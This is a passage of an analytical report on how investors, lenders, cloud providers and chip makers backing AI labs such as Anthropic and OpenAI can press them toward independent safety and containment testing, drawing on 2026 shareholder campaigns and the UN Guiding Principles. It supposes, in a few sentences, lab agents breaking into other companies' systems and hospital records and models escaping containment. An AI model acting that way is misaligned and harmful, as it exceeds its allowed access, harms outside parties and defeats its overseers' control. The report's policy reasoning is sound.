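Investors have tried acting together more than suppliers have, mostly when a company was about to list its shares. In May 2026 the comptrollers of New York City and New York State and the head of CalPERS, the Californian public pension fund, wrote a joint letter to SpaceX, which owns xAI. Together they managed more than $1 trillion (NYC Comptroller, 2026). They objected to SpaceX's reported plan for a structure unusually favourable to its management. On 11 June the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large investors, and 13 state officials who manage public money raised similar concerns, including limited shareholder rights and the independence of the board (Maryland Comptroller, *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers*, 2026). SpaceX listed the next day and raised $75 billion.

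These letters were about shareholders' rights, but Levine's October letter to Anthropic was also about AI. He asked Amodei to pause the listing until the company had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. He also thought the voluntary accord that Anthropic and other companies had signed at the White House in September was inadequate, according to Teleborsa's *Anthropic dialoga con Comptroller di New York dopo la lettera* (2026). Levine told an interviewer that it was better to take a little more time before the listing, because a catastrophic safety incident afterwards would be disastrous for the shares.

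CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reports that New York City's pension funds had over $325 billion in assets but only about $7 million of exposure to Anthropic, through private equity. Levine also couldn't threaten to keep the funds out of the IPO company's stock, because some of their money follows the Russell 3000, an index of US shares, and they would buy the stock once it joined the index. A spokesperson said they would "automatically become long-term investors", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. In May, ten state attorneys general had also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to vet OpenAI's filings carefully. They expected state pension funds to be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares, as Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports.

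An investor that has to buy has little commercial leverage, but it has good reason to care about the risk because it can't sell when it gets worried. Levine's influence came from his office and the attention his letter received. Within days, Anthropic opened talks with him. He repeated his warnings in early November, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), and Anthropic listed on 19 November, roughly on schedule.

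According to its website, SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, urged Morgan Stanley, one of the banks selling Anthropic's shares, to postpone the listing, and on 10 November it published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious. Appealing to them was sensible because a bank or a large buyer had more leverage over the listing than SOC did, but neither the banks nor enough of the buyers were willing to use it.

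Six state financial officers also wrote to Anthropic in November. Such officers look after public money, including, in many states, the pensions of teachers and other public employees. All six were among the 17 officials who had earlier signed a reply to 26 state financial officers who told asset managers in July 2025 that their engagement with companies "should be minimal to begin with" (Utah State Treasurer, *Letter from 26 State Financial Officers to Asset Managers Regarding Fiduciary Duty*, 2025). The reply, *State Officials’ Letter to Asset Managers* (Cohen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), argued that public pension funds bear the cost of risks nobody manages, and that a fund invested across the whole economy can't avoid the largest companies.

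An asset manager that joined a campaign for safer AI could therefore please 17 state officials and annoy 26 others. The two groups aren't equally rich, so the count doesn't show which has more money, but a manager with clients in both could easily decide to keep quiet. None of these letters is known to have changed how a lab tests or contains its models.

### Shareholder proposals

Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders, and OpenAI hasn't gone public, so shareholder votes on AI have so far been held at Alphabet, which owns a lab, and at the companies that back other labs.

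Microsoft's shareholders have come closest to a serious protest. At its 2025 annual meeting, over 26 per cent of the votes supported a request for a report on how well the company's human rights due diligence works. A Catholic religious order and 55 other shareholders filed the proposal again for the meeting on 8 December 2026, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). They want Microsoft to examine whether customers, such as armed forces, use its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights. They hold more than $300 million of Microsoft's stock, almost four times as much as the 2025 filers did, but a tiny part of a company worth trillions.

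Microsoft cut off some services to the Israeli military unit in September 2025, after the Guardian's reporting and before the vote, so the 26 per cent result can't have caused it. A proposal can worry a board before the vote, but the reporting seems the more likely reason.

Support at Alphabet looks lower. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) reports that Alphabet's shareholders rejected three proposals on AI risks in June 2025. A request for an independent human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising got 14.29 per cent, according to a database kept by PRI, a network of investors committed to responsible investment. A request for a report on improper use of data in AI got 12.37 per cent (PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*), and one for a report on how Alphabet checks customers who want its products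 for surveillance or military purposes got 4.50 per cent (PRI's *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas*).

Amazon's shareholders rejected a 2025 proposal for stronger board oversight of AI-related human rights risks, GeekWire reported. In 2026, Boardroom Alpha counted eight AI proposals at Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart. The one at IBM received 2.4 per cent of the vote.

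| Company | What shareholders asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (2025) | A report on whether its human rights checks work | Over 26% |
| Alphabet (2025) | An independent human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | 14.29% |
| Alphabet | A report on improper use of data in AI | 12.37% |
| Alphabet | A report on checks of surveillance and military customers | 4.50% |
| IBM (2026) | A proposal on AI | 2.4% |

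The Alphabet figures understate support among its outside shareholders. Alphabet's Class B shares, most of which its founders own, carry ten votes each. In June 2026 a proposal to give every share one vote got 31 per cent. Without the Class B votes, support would have been about 96 per cent, according to an estimate in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). If the Class B holders had a similar weight in 2025 and voted against the advertising assessment, the 14.29 per cent it received was about 44 per cent of the other votes. This rough calculation suggests that Alphabet's outside shareholders were more concerned than Microsoft's. At Palantir, the data-analysis company, 56 per cent of investors other than insiders voted for a human rights impact assessment, according to one of the Microsoft filers.

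Shareholder proposals are becoming harder to use as leverage. Environmental, social and governance proposals received considerably less support in 2026, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which hold large stakes in nearly every big US company, have also pulled back their support, according to Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026). The SEC is moving to end federal oversight of such proposals. Microsoft has agreed to preserve its shareholders' right to make them through 2027 (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026), but other companies may not do the same.

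### Does it help to engage together?

The main evidence comes from *Coordinated Engagements*, by Dimson, Karakaş and Li, who also wrote *Active Ownership*. They used records from a PRI platform on which investors agree to approach companies as a group. The records cover 31 joint projects between 2007 and 2017, in which more than 200 investment organisations approached nearly 1,000 companies in over 60 countries about environmental and social issues.

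Groups did best when one investor led the talks and the others supported it. Success was also more likely when the leader came from the company's own country and when the group had more influence. But the investors chose their own targets, which weakens this evidence, as it does the evidence in *Active Ownership*. The climate experiment used randomly chosen companies, but it tested a letter from one organisation, so nobody has measured as rigorously how much acting together adds.

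Doidge, Dyck and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Action and Governance Activism*, studied a Canadian coalition of large investors that meets company boards in private. They concluded that these meetings had led companies to strengthen shareholders' voting rights and change how they paid executives. Shareholders could vote those boards out, so the result applies more to a lab like Google DeepMind, if the votes of Alphabet's founders are set aside, than to Anthropic.

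Given the finding about leaders, a coalition on AI would need a US-based investor that has a reputation on the subject and is willing to do most of the work. Levine's office is a plausible candidate. The coalition would also need to keep its members. In early 2024, the fund management arms of JPMorgan and State Street left Climate Action 100+, in which hundreds of investors jointly press the largest polluters, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international arm. American politicians had been attacking the group for some time, and they would probably attack a coalition on AI safety too.

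### The Frontier Model Forum and the talks on standards

Cloud companies already belong to a business association of the kind factor (f) mentions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable models, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members share research and testing methods, and in 2025 they agreed to exchange information about weaknesses and threats. A lab that hears about a new way to get round safeguards can then fix its own model.

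The Forum gives its members more information and a place to talk, but little power over each other. It doesn't decide who gets servers, so a lab that ignored its advice would still get them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon belong to it as developers of their own models, so they have reasons to avoid strict rules that would bind them too.

A stronger arrangement was under discussion in September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were holding safety talks and working on an industry standards body, according to Business Today. Such cooperation among rivals is sensitive under competition law, and Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three companies didn't need one. OpenAI representatives also told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*,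 an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

Among the backers, Google matters most in these talks because it owns part of Anthropic and supplies its chips. If the body produced a standard, Google could require compliance in its next contract. Amazon and Microsoft could adopt the same standard without having negotiated it. The four-supplier problem would then be much easier to solve, because each supplier would know what to ask for and could see whether the others were asking for it.

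Critics doubt that the labs would write a demanding standard. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the government's testing agency for AI who now works at Transluce, noted that the companies were not calling for more oversight by that agency. They were planning to set the terms of their audits and choose the auditors. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, thinks the largest companies will use safety as a reason to shut out smaller competitors. He may be right about the motive, but a rule that keeps out careless newcomers could still reduce harm. A standard that each lab already meets would be a more serious problem, because it would change nothing and give backers an excuse to stop asking for more.

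The clearest case so far of one company's conduct changing another's involves two AI labs. OpenAI's agreements with embedded evaluators are weaker than Anthropic's, but they probably wouldn't exist in their present form if Anthropic hadn't made such agreements first. No cloud company, chip supplier or investor is known to have produced a comparable change through a joint effort.

### Rules, audits and enforcement

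A government can solve the free-rider problem in a way that suppliers can't, because a law applies to every lab whether or not its backers care. A backer could ask a government to require outside testing by law, appoint public inspectors, or act against a lab that has broken the law.

Companies in other industries have asked for rules on themselves and their partners. Shift describes oil and gas companies that jointly pressed a government to improve its transparency requirements before they bid for concessions, so that no company would lose a bid by behaving better. In 2014 eight clothing brands wrote to Cambodia's deputy prime minister that they were "ready to factor higher wages" into their prices. This answered the usual objection that buyers would leave if wages rose. Cloud companies could similarly tell Congress that they would accept a testing law and the delays that came with it.

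Backers could ask for more monitoring without calling for a new institution. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models that some companies submit voluntarily. Backers could support making this testing compulsory and funding enough staff to do it.

Enforcement depends on evidence, which backers often have. In June 2026 SOC complained to the SEC that SpaceX's filing had left out important facts about xAI, including the departure of its co-founders (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, 2026). SOC could only work from public information. In October eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had concealed risks and had inadequate safeguards. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent servers to OpenAI, presumably know things that would help a court decide whether the allegations are true.

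### What backers have lobbied for

In 2025 several of the largest backers instead lobbied to limit state regulation of AI. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the ban. The Senate removed the ban from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1.

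The companies had a reasonable complaint, since fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow and might not make anyone safer. But Congress had no federal safety law to replace them, so the ban would have removed protections without adding any.

AI companies, their executives and their investors have also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political funds, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its founding donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns shares in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigns for a single, light set of national rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Meta also set up political funds. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February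 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Anthropic's record is also open to criticism. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, accused Anthropic in November of trying to weaken proposed AI laws in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. A company can ask for amendments without opposing a law, and the accusation accompanied a campaign against Anthropic's listing. Still, any backer that owns Anthropic's shares because it trusts the company on regulation should ask what those amendments were.

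In the Commentary to Principle 16, Ruggie wrote that companies should strive for coherence between their responsibility to respect human rights and their wider activities, including "lobbying activities where human rights are at stake". This doesn't oblige a company to support every bill presented as a safety measure. Suppose a cloud company's contracts require labs to run certain tests, but the company lobbies against a law requiring the same tests. It could argue that a contract is easier to update than a statute, and that would be coherent if it also proposed a better law. If it proposed nothing, it would be opposing a law that would make its own contracts easier to enforce.

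Shift goes further and says that a company that actively lobbies against laws that would protect people risks contributing to the harm, even if other companies do the same. That could move a backer from the "directly linked" category to the "contributing" one, where it would owe a remedy. The objection is that legislators make the decision, and companies have a right to argue with them. Shift's view seems right for a company that leads a campaign against a law and knows what harm the law was meant to prevent, but it is a stretch to apply it to a bank whose trade association signed a letter.

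The incoherence often starts with trade associations, because a company's human rights staff may not know what lobbyists are saying on its behalf. Campbell's left the Grocery Manufacturers Association in 2017, citing its own purpose and principles, including its position on food labelling. Unilever reviewed its trade associations' climate positions and committed to correcting mismatches with its own. The Swedish pension fund AP7, BNP Paribas Asset Management and the Church of England Pensions Board developed a standard for investors on climate lobbying. Nearly all pension funds own shares in Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, and they could ask these companies for the same review of AI lobbying without needing leverage over any lab.

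### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

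Google and Nvidia are the two backers among the signatories. Their promises concern their own controls, which makes sense for Google as a developer but commits Nvidia to little as a seller of chips. No reported term of the accord requires a supplier to check whether its customers are keeping their promises. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told Trump in September that there was too much alarm about AI and that companies could choose their own pace.

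Levine was right that the accord can't achieve much by itself, but it does settle what to ask for, which would otherwise take suppliers months to negotiate. All the large independent labs, and the parent companies of two others, have publicly agreed to an external auditor. A cloud provider could add one sentence to its next contract with a lab, requiring the lab to keep its commitments under the accord and giving the provider a right to see the auditor's conclusions. The promise would then be legally binding between those two companies. A lab would find it embarrassing to refuse a term it had already agreed to at the White House, especially if every supplier asked for it.

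### The June 2026 order

The US government has much more leverage over an AI lab than any backer does. In June it imposed export controls that suspended access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*, Anthropic had dismissed the White House's concern that users could get round the safeguards on Fable 5. The order came on a Friday, and Anthropic's staff were in Washington the following week trying to resolve the dispute. The suspension took one of Anthropic's main products off the market while the company was preparing to sell shares.

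Amazon could have refused to list Fable 5, but Anthropic would have kept selling it through Google, Microsoft and its own service. If Amazon had suspended servers, Anthropic might have sued for breach of contract. The government's order stopped access through every channel at once, and the government didn't have to worry about losing a customer. Fortune's *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026) treated the order as a sign that the government could shut a product down.

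This makes an appeal to government look attractive to a backer with little leverage, but the backer doesn't control how the government responds. The same administration had moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Trump has called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax". A government can use a real safety concern as a pretext to punish a company it dislikes for other reasons. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

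Whether the June order was justified depends on how easily users could have bypassed the safeguards, and the government was better placed to press that question than a cloud company with shares in Anthropic. But a backer that asks officials to act against one lab may end up helping them act against the more careful lab. Asking for a rule that binds all the labs is slower but reduces that risk. A backer with evidence against a particular lab would do better to take it to a regulator or a state attorney general who has to prove the case in court.

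## What to do when leverage is lacking

Many backers have no evidence to take to a regulator and little hold over the lab. A pension fund with a few million dollars of Anthropic's stock may write to the company, join other funds' letters and get only polite replies. Ruggie dealt with this situation in the Commentary to Principle 19. For a company that is directly linked to a harm but hasn't contributed to it, he described four steps:

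1. If the company has leverage to prevent or reduce the harm, it should use it.
2. If it lacks leverage, it should see whether it can gain some.
3. If it can't, it should consider ending the relationship, after a credible assessment of whether leaving would itself damage people's rights.
4. For as long as the abuse continues and the company stays, it should be able to show its continuing efforts to reduce the harm. It should also be prepared to accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences of staying.

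The third step only requires the company to consider leaving, so a backer that honestly considers it and stays hasn't ignored Principle 19. But the fourth step applies for as long as the harm continues. A cloud provider that stays with a lab whose agents keep breaking into other companies' systems must be able to show what it has recently done about the break-ins. If its other customers leave or a victim sues, it can't defend itself by saying that the Principles allowed it to stay.

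Ruggie added that the more complex the situation, the stronger the case for independent expert advice. Most decisions about AI labs will need it, since few banks or pension funds can judge whether a lab's containment is good enough.

### The matrix in the Interpretive Guide

The United Nations Interpretive Guide arranges these steps in a matrix, according to whether a company has leverage and whether the relationship is crucial to it.

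| | The company has leverage | The company lacks leverage |
|---|---|---|
| The relationship is crucial | **A.** Try to reduce the risk that the abuse continues or happens again. If that fails, go on to B. | **B.** Try to gain leverage, and use it if that works. If it doesn't, consider leaving, or show what the company has done to reduce the abuse and recognise what staying may bring. |
| The relationship isn't crucial | **C.** Try to reduce the risk. If that fails, take steps to leave. | **D.** Look at the reasonable ways of gaining leverage. If there are none, or they fail, consider leaving. |

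The Guide's entry for A stops at the words "If unsuccessful", and going on to B is the obvious reading.

Only cell C contains a firm instruction to leave. A company with leverage therefore faces a stricter rule than one without, which seems reasonable because the stronger company learns more from a refusal. If a supplier that a lab can't easily replace asks for a containment test, offers to pay for it and is still refused, the supplier knows that the lab won't run the test. A small shareholder whose letter goes unanswered learns less, because the lab may not have read it.

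Cell C is still open to dispute. Ruggie defines leverage as the ability to bring about change, so a company that has tried everything and failed arguably never had any and belongs in D. The cell makes sense only if "leverage" means what the company appeared to have at the start. A company could also object that under Ruggie's Commentary it need only "consider" ending the relationship, and that the Guide isn't supposed to add to the Principles. A powerful backer therefore has some room to argue for staying, but it should need a much better reason than a weak backer would.

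The matrix also gives backers a reason to understate their leverage. Amazon would rather be in D than in C, and can point to its non-voting shares. But leverage of any kind counts, including what Amazon gets from its servers and its sales of Claude, so it can't consider only its role as a shareholder.

### When is a relationship crucial?

Ruggie considers a relationship crucial if the partner provides an essential product or service that the company can't reasonably get elsewhere, such as a vital car part that only one factory makes.

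The backers of AI labs are mostly in the opposite position, because they provide what the labs need and receive money in return. A lab offers its shareholders a chance of profit, and pays interest to its lenders and rent to its cloud providers. None of these is a product or service that a backer needs in order to operate, and a backer can earn money elsewhere, though perhaps less of it.

A relationship can be worth a great deal of money without being essential to a company's operations. Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares* valued Amazon's holding in December 2026 at $386 billion, or 13.6 per cent of Amazon's market value, counting notes it could still convert into shares. Losing it would be very painful, but Amazon could still deliver parcels and rent out servers the next day. SpaceX earns about a third of its revenue from Anthropic, but would still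 own the chips if Anthropic left.

A backer could instead have a crucial relationship with a lab as a buyer of its models. Microsoft has built much of its Copilot range of assistants on OpenAI's models, but it has since added Anthropic's, so it would struggle to show that OpenAI has no reasonable substitute.

The best argument for a wider meaning is that Ruggie wrote "could be deemed", which leaves room for other kinds of crucial relationship. A small computing company that gets 90% of its income from one lab has a fair case, because losing the lab might bankrupt it, and bankruptcy ends a business as surely as losing an essential part does. But if any large sum made a relationship crucial, the biggest backers, which usually have the most leverage, would have the most freedom to stay. Ruggie also said a company that stays should be prepared to accept financial loss, so it would be strange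 if the prospect of loss were enough to excuse it from leaving.

Most backers therefore belong in the bottom row. This makes little difference to a weak backer, which should look for leverage and consider leaving in both B and D, but it matters a lot for a strong one. If Amazon's stake made Anthropic crucial to it, Amazon would need to look for more leverage after failing to change Anthropic's conduct. Because the stake doesn't make Anthropic crucial, Amazon should take steps to leave instead.

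When a company stays in a relationship because it is crucial, the UN Development Programme's draft guide *Human Rights Due Diligence and the Environment (HRDD+E)* (2023) advises it to publish how it reached its decision, what criteria it used and what it is doing about the harm. In the longer term, the company should reduce its reliance on the partner. The small computing company could do this by finding other customers.

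### Looking for more leverage

Ruggie suggested helping the partner and working with others, and UNDP turns the search for leverage into a decision tree. The company asks whether it can prevent or deal with the harm using

1. the influence it already has;
2. more influence, gained by its own actions;
3. influence gained through other companies or organisations;
4. joint action with governments, companies and campaign groups.

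At each stage, the company also asks whether the result would be sufficient. It considers replacing the partner only after all four have failed, and then asks whether it can do so without harmful consequences. If it can't, it should be ready to justify the delay in leaving. UNDP wrote for buyers replacing a supplier, but a cloud provider can ask the same question about replacing a customer.

The decision tree makes it harder to give up early, because a bank that emails a lab once and gets no reply has finished only the first stage. According to *Remedy and Leverage*, a note by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, a company should try to build leverage even when its partner would hardly notice if the company left. It suggests, among other things, that a buyer change its own purchasing practices. A venture fund could do the equivalent by dropping a growth target it had set for a lab.

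A company can build some of its leverage internally. Foley Hoag, an American law firm, points out that leverage isn't fixed and recommends giving key staff enough knowledge of each partner to raise concerns. A lender whose staff don't know what a containment test is won't ask for one, however much the lab needs its money.

A fund with shares in thousands of companies can't do this for all of them. UNDP advises prioritizing the partners that could do the most severe harm, rather than those where the company spends the most or has the most influence. An index fund could then reasonably spend more time on Anthropic than on a much larger holding in a supermarket chain.

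The four backers below are simplified, but most of their deal terms come from Anthropic's recent deals. Each is directly linked to a harm, such as a series of break-ins by the lab's agents, and wants the lab to accept independent containment tests.

### A fund with non-voting shares

The fund holds $200 million of a listed lab's non-voting stock. It can write to management, criticise the lab in public and sell its shares. None of these is likely to change the lab's testing, so the fund probably belongs in D.

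The fund could also gain a little leverage cheaply by buying some voting shares. Under US rules in force in 2026, someone who has held $25,000 of a company's voting stock for a year can generally propose a resolution for the annual meeting. At Anthropic the founders could vote it down, but the fund would get a public answer from the board and see how many other shareholders agreed. The fund could also ask the largest non-voting holders to make the same request, since Amazon and Google have more access to management than any fund.

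The best time to gain leverage is when the lab next raises money, because the fund can ask for the right to see independent test results before it invests more. At Anthropic, the end of the restrictions on selling also matters. According to Protos, these block Amazon's sales for 27 days after the offering was priced, then release only 1.8 per cent, and last up to a year in all. A non-voting holder under similar terms can't credibly threaten to sell until some time in 2027. Even then, a $200 million sale wouldn't move the price much, so the fund's published reasons for selling would matter more than the sale.

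The fund has exhausted its efforts once the lab has refused a joint request, raised new money without granting the right to see test results, and faced public criticism without changing its testing. If the lab isn't planning to raise money, the fund shouldn't wait indefinitely for it to do so. The end of the selling restrictions is a sensible deadline, because the fund can then sell, so staying is a choice.

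### A bondholder

Anthropic's chip financing in the autumn of 2026 shows how much a bond buyer can get before the sale closes. Mint's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield in chip-financing deal*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Blackstone's funds would buy $9 billion of junior debt, whose holders lose money before senior lenders do, and receive more than 10 per cent a year. Borrowers with similar ratings typically pay around 7 per cent. Three extra percentage points on $9 billion come to $270 million a year, and an independent containment test would cost a small fraction of that.

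Buyers have less success when they ask for information. Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say* reports that in an earlier sale of $4.6 billion of notes, some possible buyers didn't get the detailed look at Anthropic's finances that lenders normally receive, and some of them dropped out. A lender that can't get the accounts is unlikely to get the safety tests by asking alone.

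Bond managers expect the main rating agencies to rate Anthropic's debt as junk, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears*, and many pension funds and insurers may not buy junk bonds. Having fewer possible buyers could strengthen each one's position. Another $9 billion of the junior debt was still to be sold in the months after the Blackstone deal, and its buyers could strengthen their position further by agreeing to ask for the same safety report.

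They could also write to the rating agencies. *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (The Business Times, 2026) describes loan terms that show why this might work. In September 2026, banks led by Morgan Stanley enlarged Anthropic's credit line to $15 billion, with an interest margin of 0.75 percentage points at an A rating and 1.25 at BBB-. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, the difference would be $75 million a year. If an agency lowered the rating because of repeated break-ins, borrowing would cost Anthropic more, even if no lender had mentioned safety. The banks could also have tied the margin directly to an independent test.

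Lenders are best placed to demand safety conditions before they commit money, and some have already committed it. The Business Times reports that Anthropic can choose to borrow a further $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google through convertible notes. Unless the agreements contain unreported safety terms, the three companies have promised this money without safety conditions.

After the sale closes, a bondholder is in D and has little to do until the lab borrows again or asks bondholders to change the terms, which may not happen for years. The bondholder will therefore have tried what it can perhaps within a few months, once the lab has declined its request and the other holders have declined to join it. An investor who hasn't yet bought has an easier decision, since the Guide advises against entering a relationship in which a company can't reduce the risk of abuse.

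### A compute lessor with 90 days' notice

This lessor resembles SpaceX. Elon Musk's dealings with Anthropic show how quickly leverage can change. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* recounts that in February 2026 he complained on X that Claude was biased against several groups and told Anthropic to "Fix it". He ran a competing lab then and had no way to make Anthropic do anything. By the autumn, SpaceX was probably supplying nearly half of the computing Anthropic paid for.

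Until the fixed periods in the contracts end in early 2027, the lessor can only ask for changes. After that it has real leverage, and the relationship isn't crucial because it can rent the chips to somebody else, so the lessor falls in case C.

A backer can gain more leverage by making its threat precise. It could tell the lab in December that it will give 90 days' notice in January unless independent testers have started work, and that it will withdraw the notice if they start within that period. The lab would then know what to do and by when. The backer could do even better by writing the same condition into the next contract amendment, with an outside evaluator judging whether the lab has met it.

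A lessor that promises to be gentle weakens its threat to end the lease, because a lab that expects extra time has less reason to agree quickly. Musk wrote that SpaceX wouldn't leave Anthropic "hanging" and would give it a reasonable "off-ramp", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. But such a promise also protects hospitals and businesses that use the lab's models, and Ruggie's third step requires the lessor to consider them. The lessor could protect these customers and still keep pressure on the lab by offering extra time to serve existing customers but none to train new models.

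The lessor has exhausted its efforts if the tests still haven't started when the 90 days end. It shouldn't postpone the notice for long, because the threat will weaken each month as the lab arranges other capacity throughout 2027.

### A chip maker with more orders than it can fill

A chip maker with a long waiting list loses almost nothing by refusing one lab, because the next customer will pay the same price, so its threat is more believable than the lessor's. If the lab buys directly and needs the chips soon, the chip maker belongs in C.

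The chip maker may belong in D if the lab rents the chips from cloud companies, because it then doesn't decide who uses them and may not even know. It can gain leverage by asking cloud companies which labs the chips are for and by publishing the safety conditions for priority in chip orders. Buying shares in the lab is less promising. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* reports that Nvidia put $10 billion into Anthropic's non-voting stock alongside the listing. Nvidia now has more to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic, but the stock gives it no votes.

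The chip maker has its best opportunities to press a lab when it allocates a new generation of chips and when a customer asks for early delivery. These opportunities last only as long as the shortage. If the waiting list disappears, the chip maker will need the lab's orders again and will probably find reasons not to press.

A chip maker has exhausted its efforts after one round of allocation in which it explained the testing condition, offered the lab earlier delivery for meeting it, and moved the lab down the queue for refusing. A second round would add little, because the lab has shown that it would rather wait for chips than accept the tests. If the chips go through cloud companies that won't cooperate, the chip maker needs to seek help from other chip makers and the government before giving up.

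### How long a backer can wait

Ruggie wrote that the more severe the abuse, the more quickly the company needs to see change before deciding whether to leave, though he gave no number of days. He was discussing crucial relationships, but it would make no sense to allow more time where leaving is easier, and UNDP applies the same rule to all relationships.

Shareholder engagement usually takes longer than severe harm allows. The successful engagements in *Active Ownership* took about a year and a half on average, and a lab can release several models in that time. A fund can reasonably take 18 months to get a lab to improve its complaints procedure, but if the lab's agents are getting into hospital records, the fund should expect new controls within weeks.

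Waiting also carries risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's poor containment creates a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each month. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 3 per cent over a three-month wait and about 17 per cent over an 18-month wait. Nobody knows the real monthly figure, which could be far lower, but a backer that believes the danger is serious should work through its options quickly.

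Ruggie's sequence works best for harm that continues. If a factory underpays its workers, a buyer can press for a few months, see whether wages rise and try again. But if a model helps someone release an engineered virus, the backer cannot try again, and its readiness to accept the consequences does not help the people killed. A backer that starts its months of pressure only after an abuse will be too late to prevent this kind of harm.

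The Principles cover this case, because they also expect a company to act on harm that hasn't happened yet. The backer should count time from when it learns of the danger, and judge progress by the lab's precautions rather than by whether people have been hurt. It could decide in advance to treat a skipped test, a refusal to show results or a second escape by an agent as a failure to change. UNDP suggests agreeing on an improvement plan with the partner, and the plan could include these points and their dates.

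This method will sometimes lead a backer to leave a lab that would never have harmed anyone. For example, the lab might have skipped a test because a better one had replaced it. Independent experts can catch some of these mistakes, and a short suspension is a better first response to an unclear sign than a complete break. But if the possible harm is irreversible, some unnecessary departures are acceptable.

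The 90-day notice period is too long for an emergency. If a lessor learned that a dangerous model was about to escape, the lab could keep using the lessor's servers for three months. Only a right to suspend service immediately would help, and the lessor needs to negotiate that right in advance. Bondholders and shareholders have no equivalent power, so they can only help before an emergency.

### Does the duty have a cost limit?

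A shareholder could object that Principle 19 sets no limit on how much a company must spend or lose. A public dispute with Anthropic could cost Amazon tens of billions of dollars through its stake. A rule that might require losses of any size, for any harm, gives directors little guidance and may lead them to ignore it.

The texts set some limits on what a company has to do. Under Principle 14, the means a company uses vary with its size and the severity of the harm, although its responsibility to respect human rights doesn't shrink. A charity with $50 million of stock can meet its responsibility with a few well-informed letters and a joint request, whereas Amazon would also have to use its contracts and its sales channel. A company in cell D need only look for "reasonable" ways of gaining leverage. It has to consider leaving but doesn't necessarily have to leave.

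The objection is also weaker against asking than against leaving. Most of what a backer can do in the first two steps costs very little. Amazon can ask for an independent test at its next negotiation with Anthropic without risking the value of its stake.

But the Principles contain no formula for how much money a company should give up to reduce a given risk to people, and two honest boards could reach different answers in the same case. Ruggie accepted this when he wrote that the Principles weren't a tool kit to take off the shelf. A board can at least record the cost it expected, the harm it was trying to prevent and why it did no more, so that outsiders can judge whether the cost justified its decision or was only an excuse.

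### Can a backer keep trying for ever?

The sequence seems easy for a fund to evade if it wants to keep its shares. The fund can write to the lab every year, report that dialogue continues and never reach the third step. It can always join another coalition or request another meeting, and nobody outside the fund can prove that the next letter won't work.

Under Principle 20, the main safeguard, a company should check whether its response is working, using suitable indicators and feedback from outside, including from the people affected. The number of meetings a fund holds with a lab does not measure the lab's conduct. A better indicator would be the number of models the lab has released without independent tests since the fund first wrote to it. UNDP adds that if the company's efforts have failed, it should ask whether they could produce a different outcome. A fund that sends the same letter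 for the third time has no good reason to expect one.

The fund should also set a deadline before it begins, and publish it if it can. If the deadline passes without a change, the fund would need a specific reason to stay, such as a funding round expected in March. A general belief in engagement wouldn't be enough. OHCHR has warned that continued inaction can turn a direct link into contribution, which adds some pressure.

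This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the fund still judges its own efforts and no authority enforces its deadline. A fund determined to stay can extend the deadline each year, but its own members and campaign groups can then use the public record of broken deadlines against it.

### What if a worse backer takes the place?

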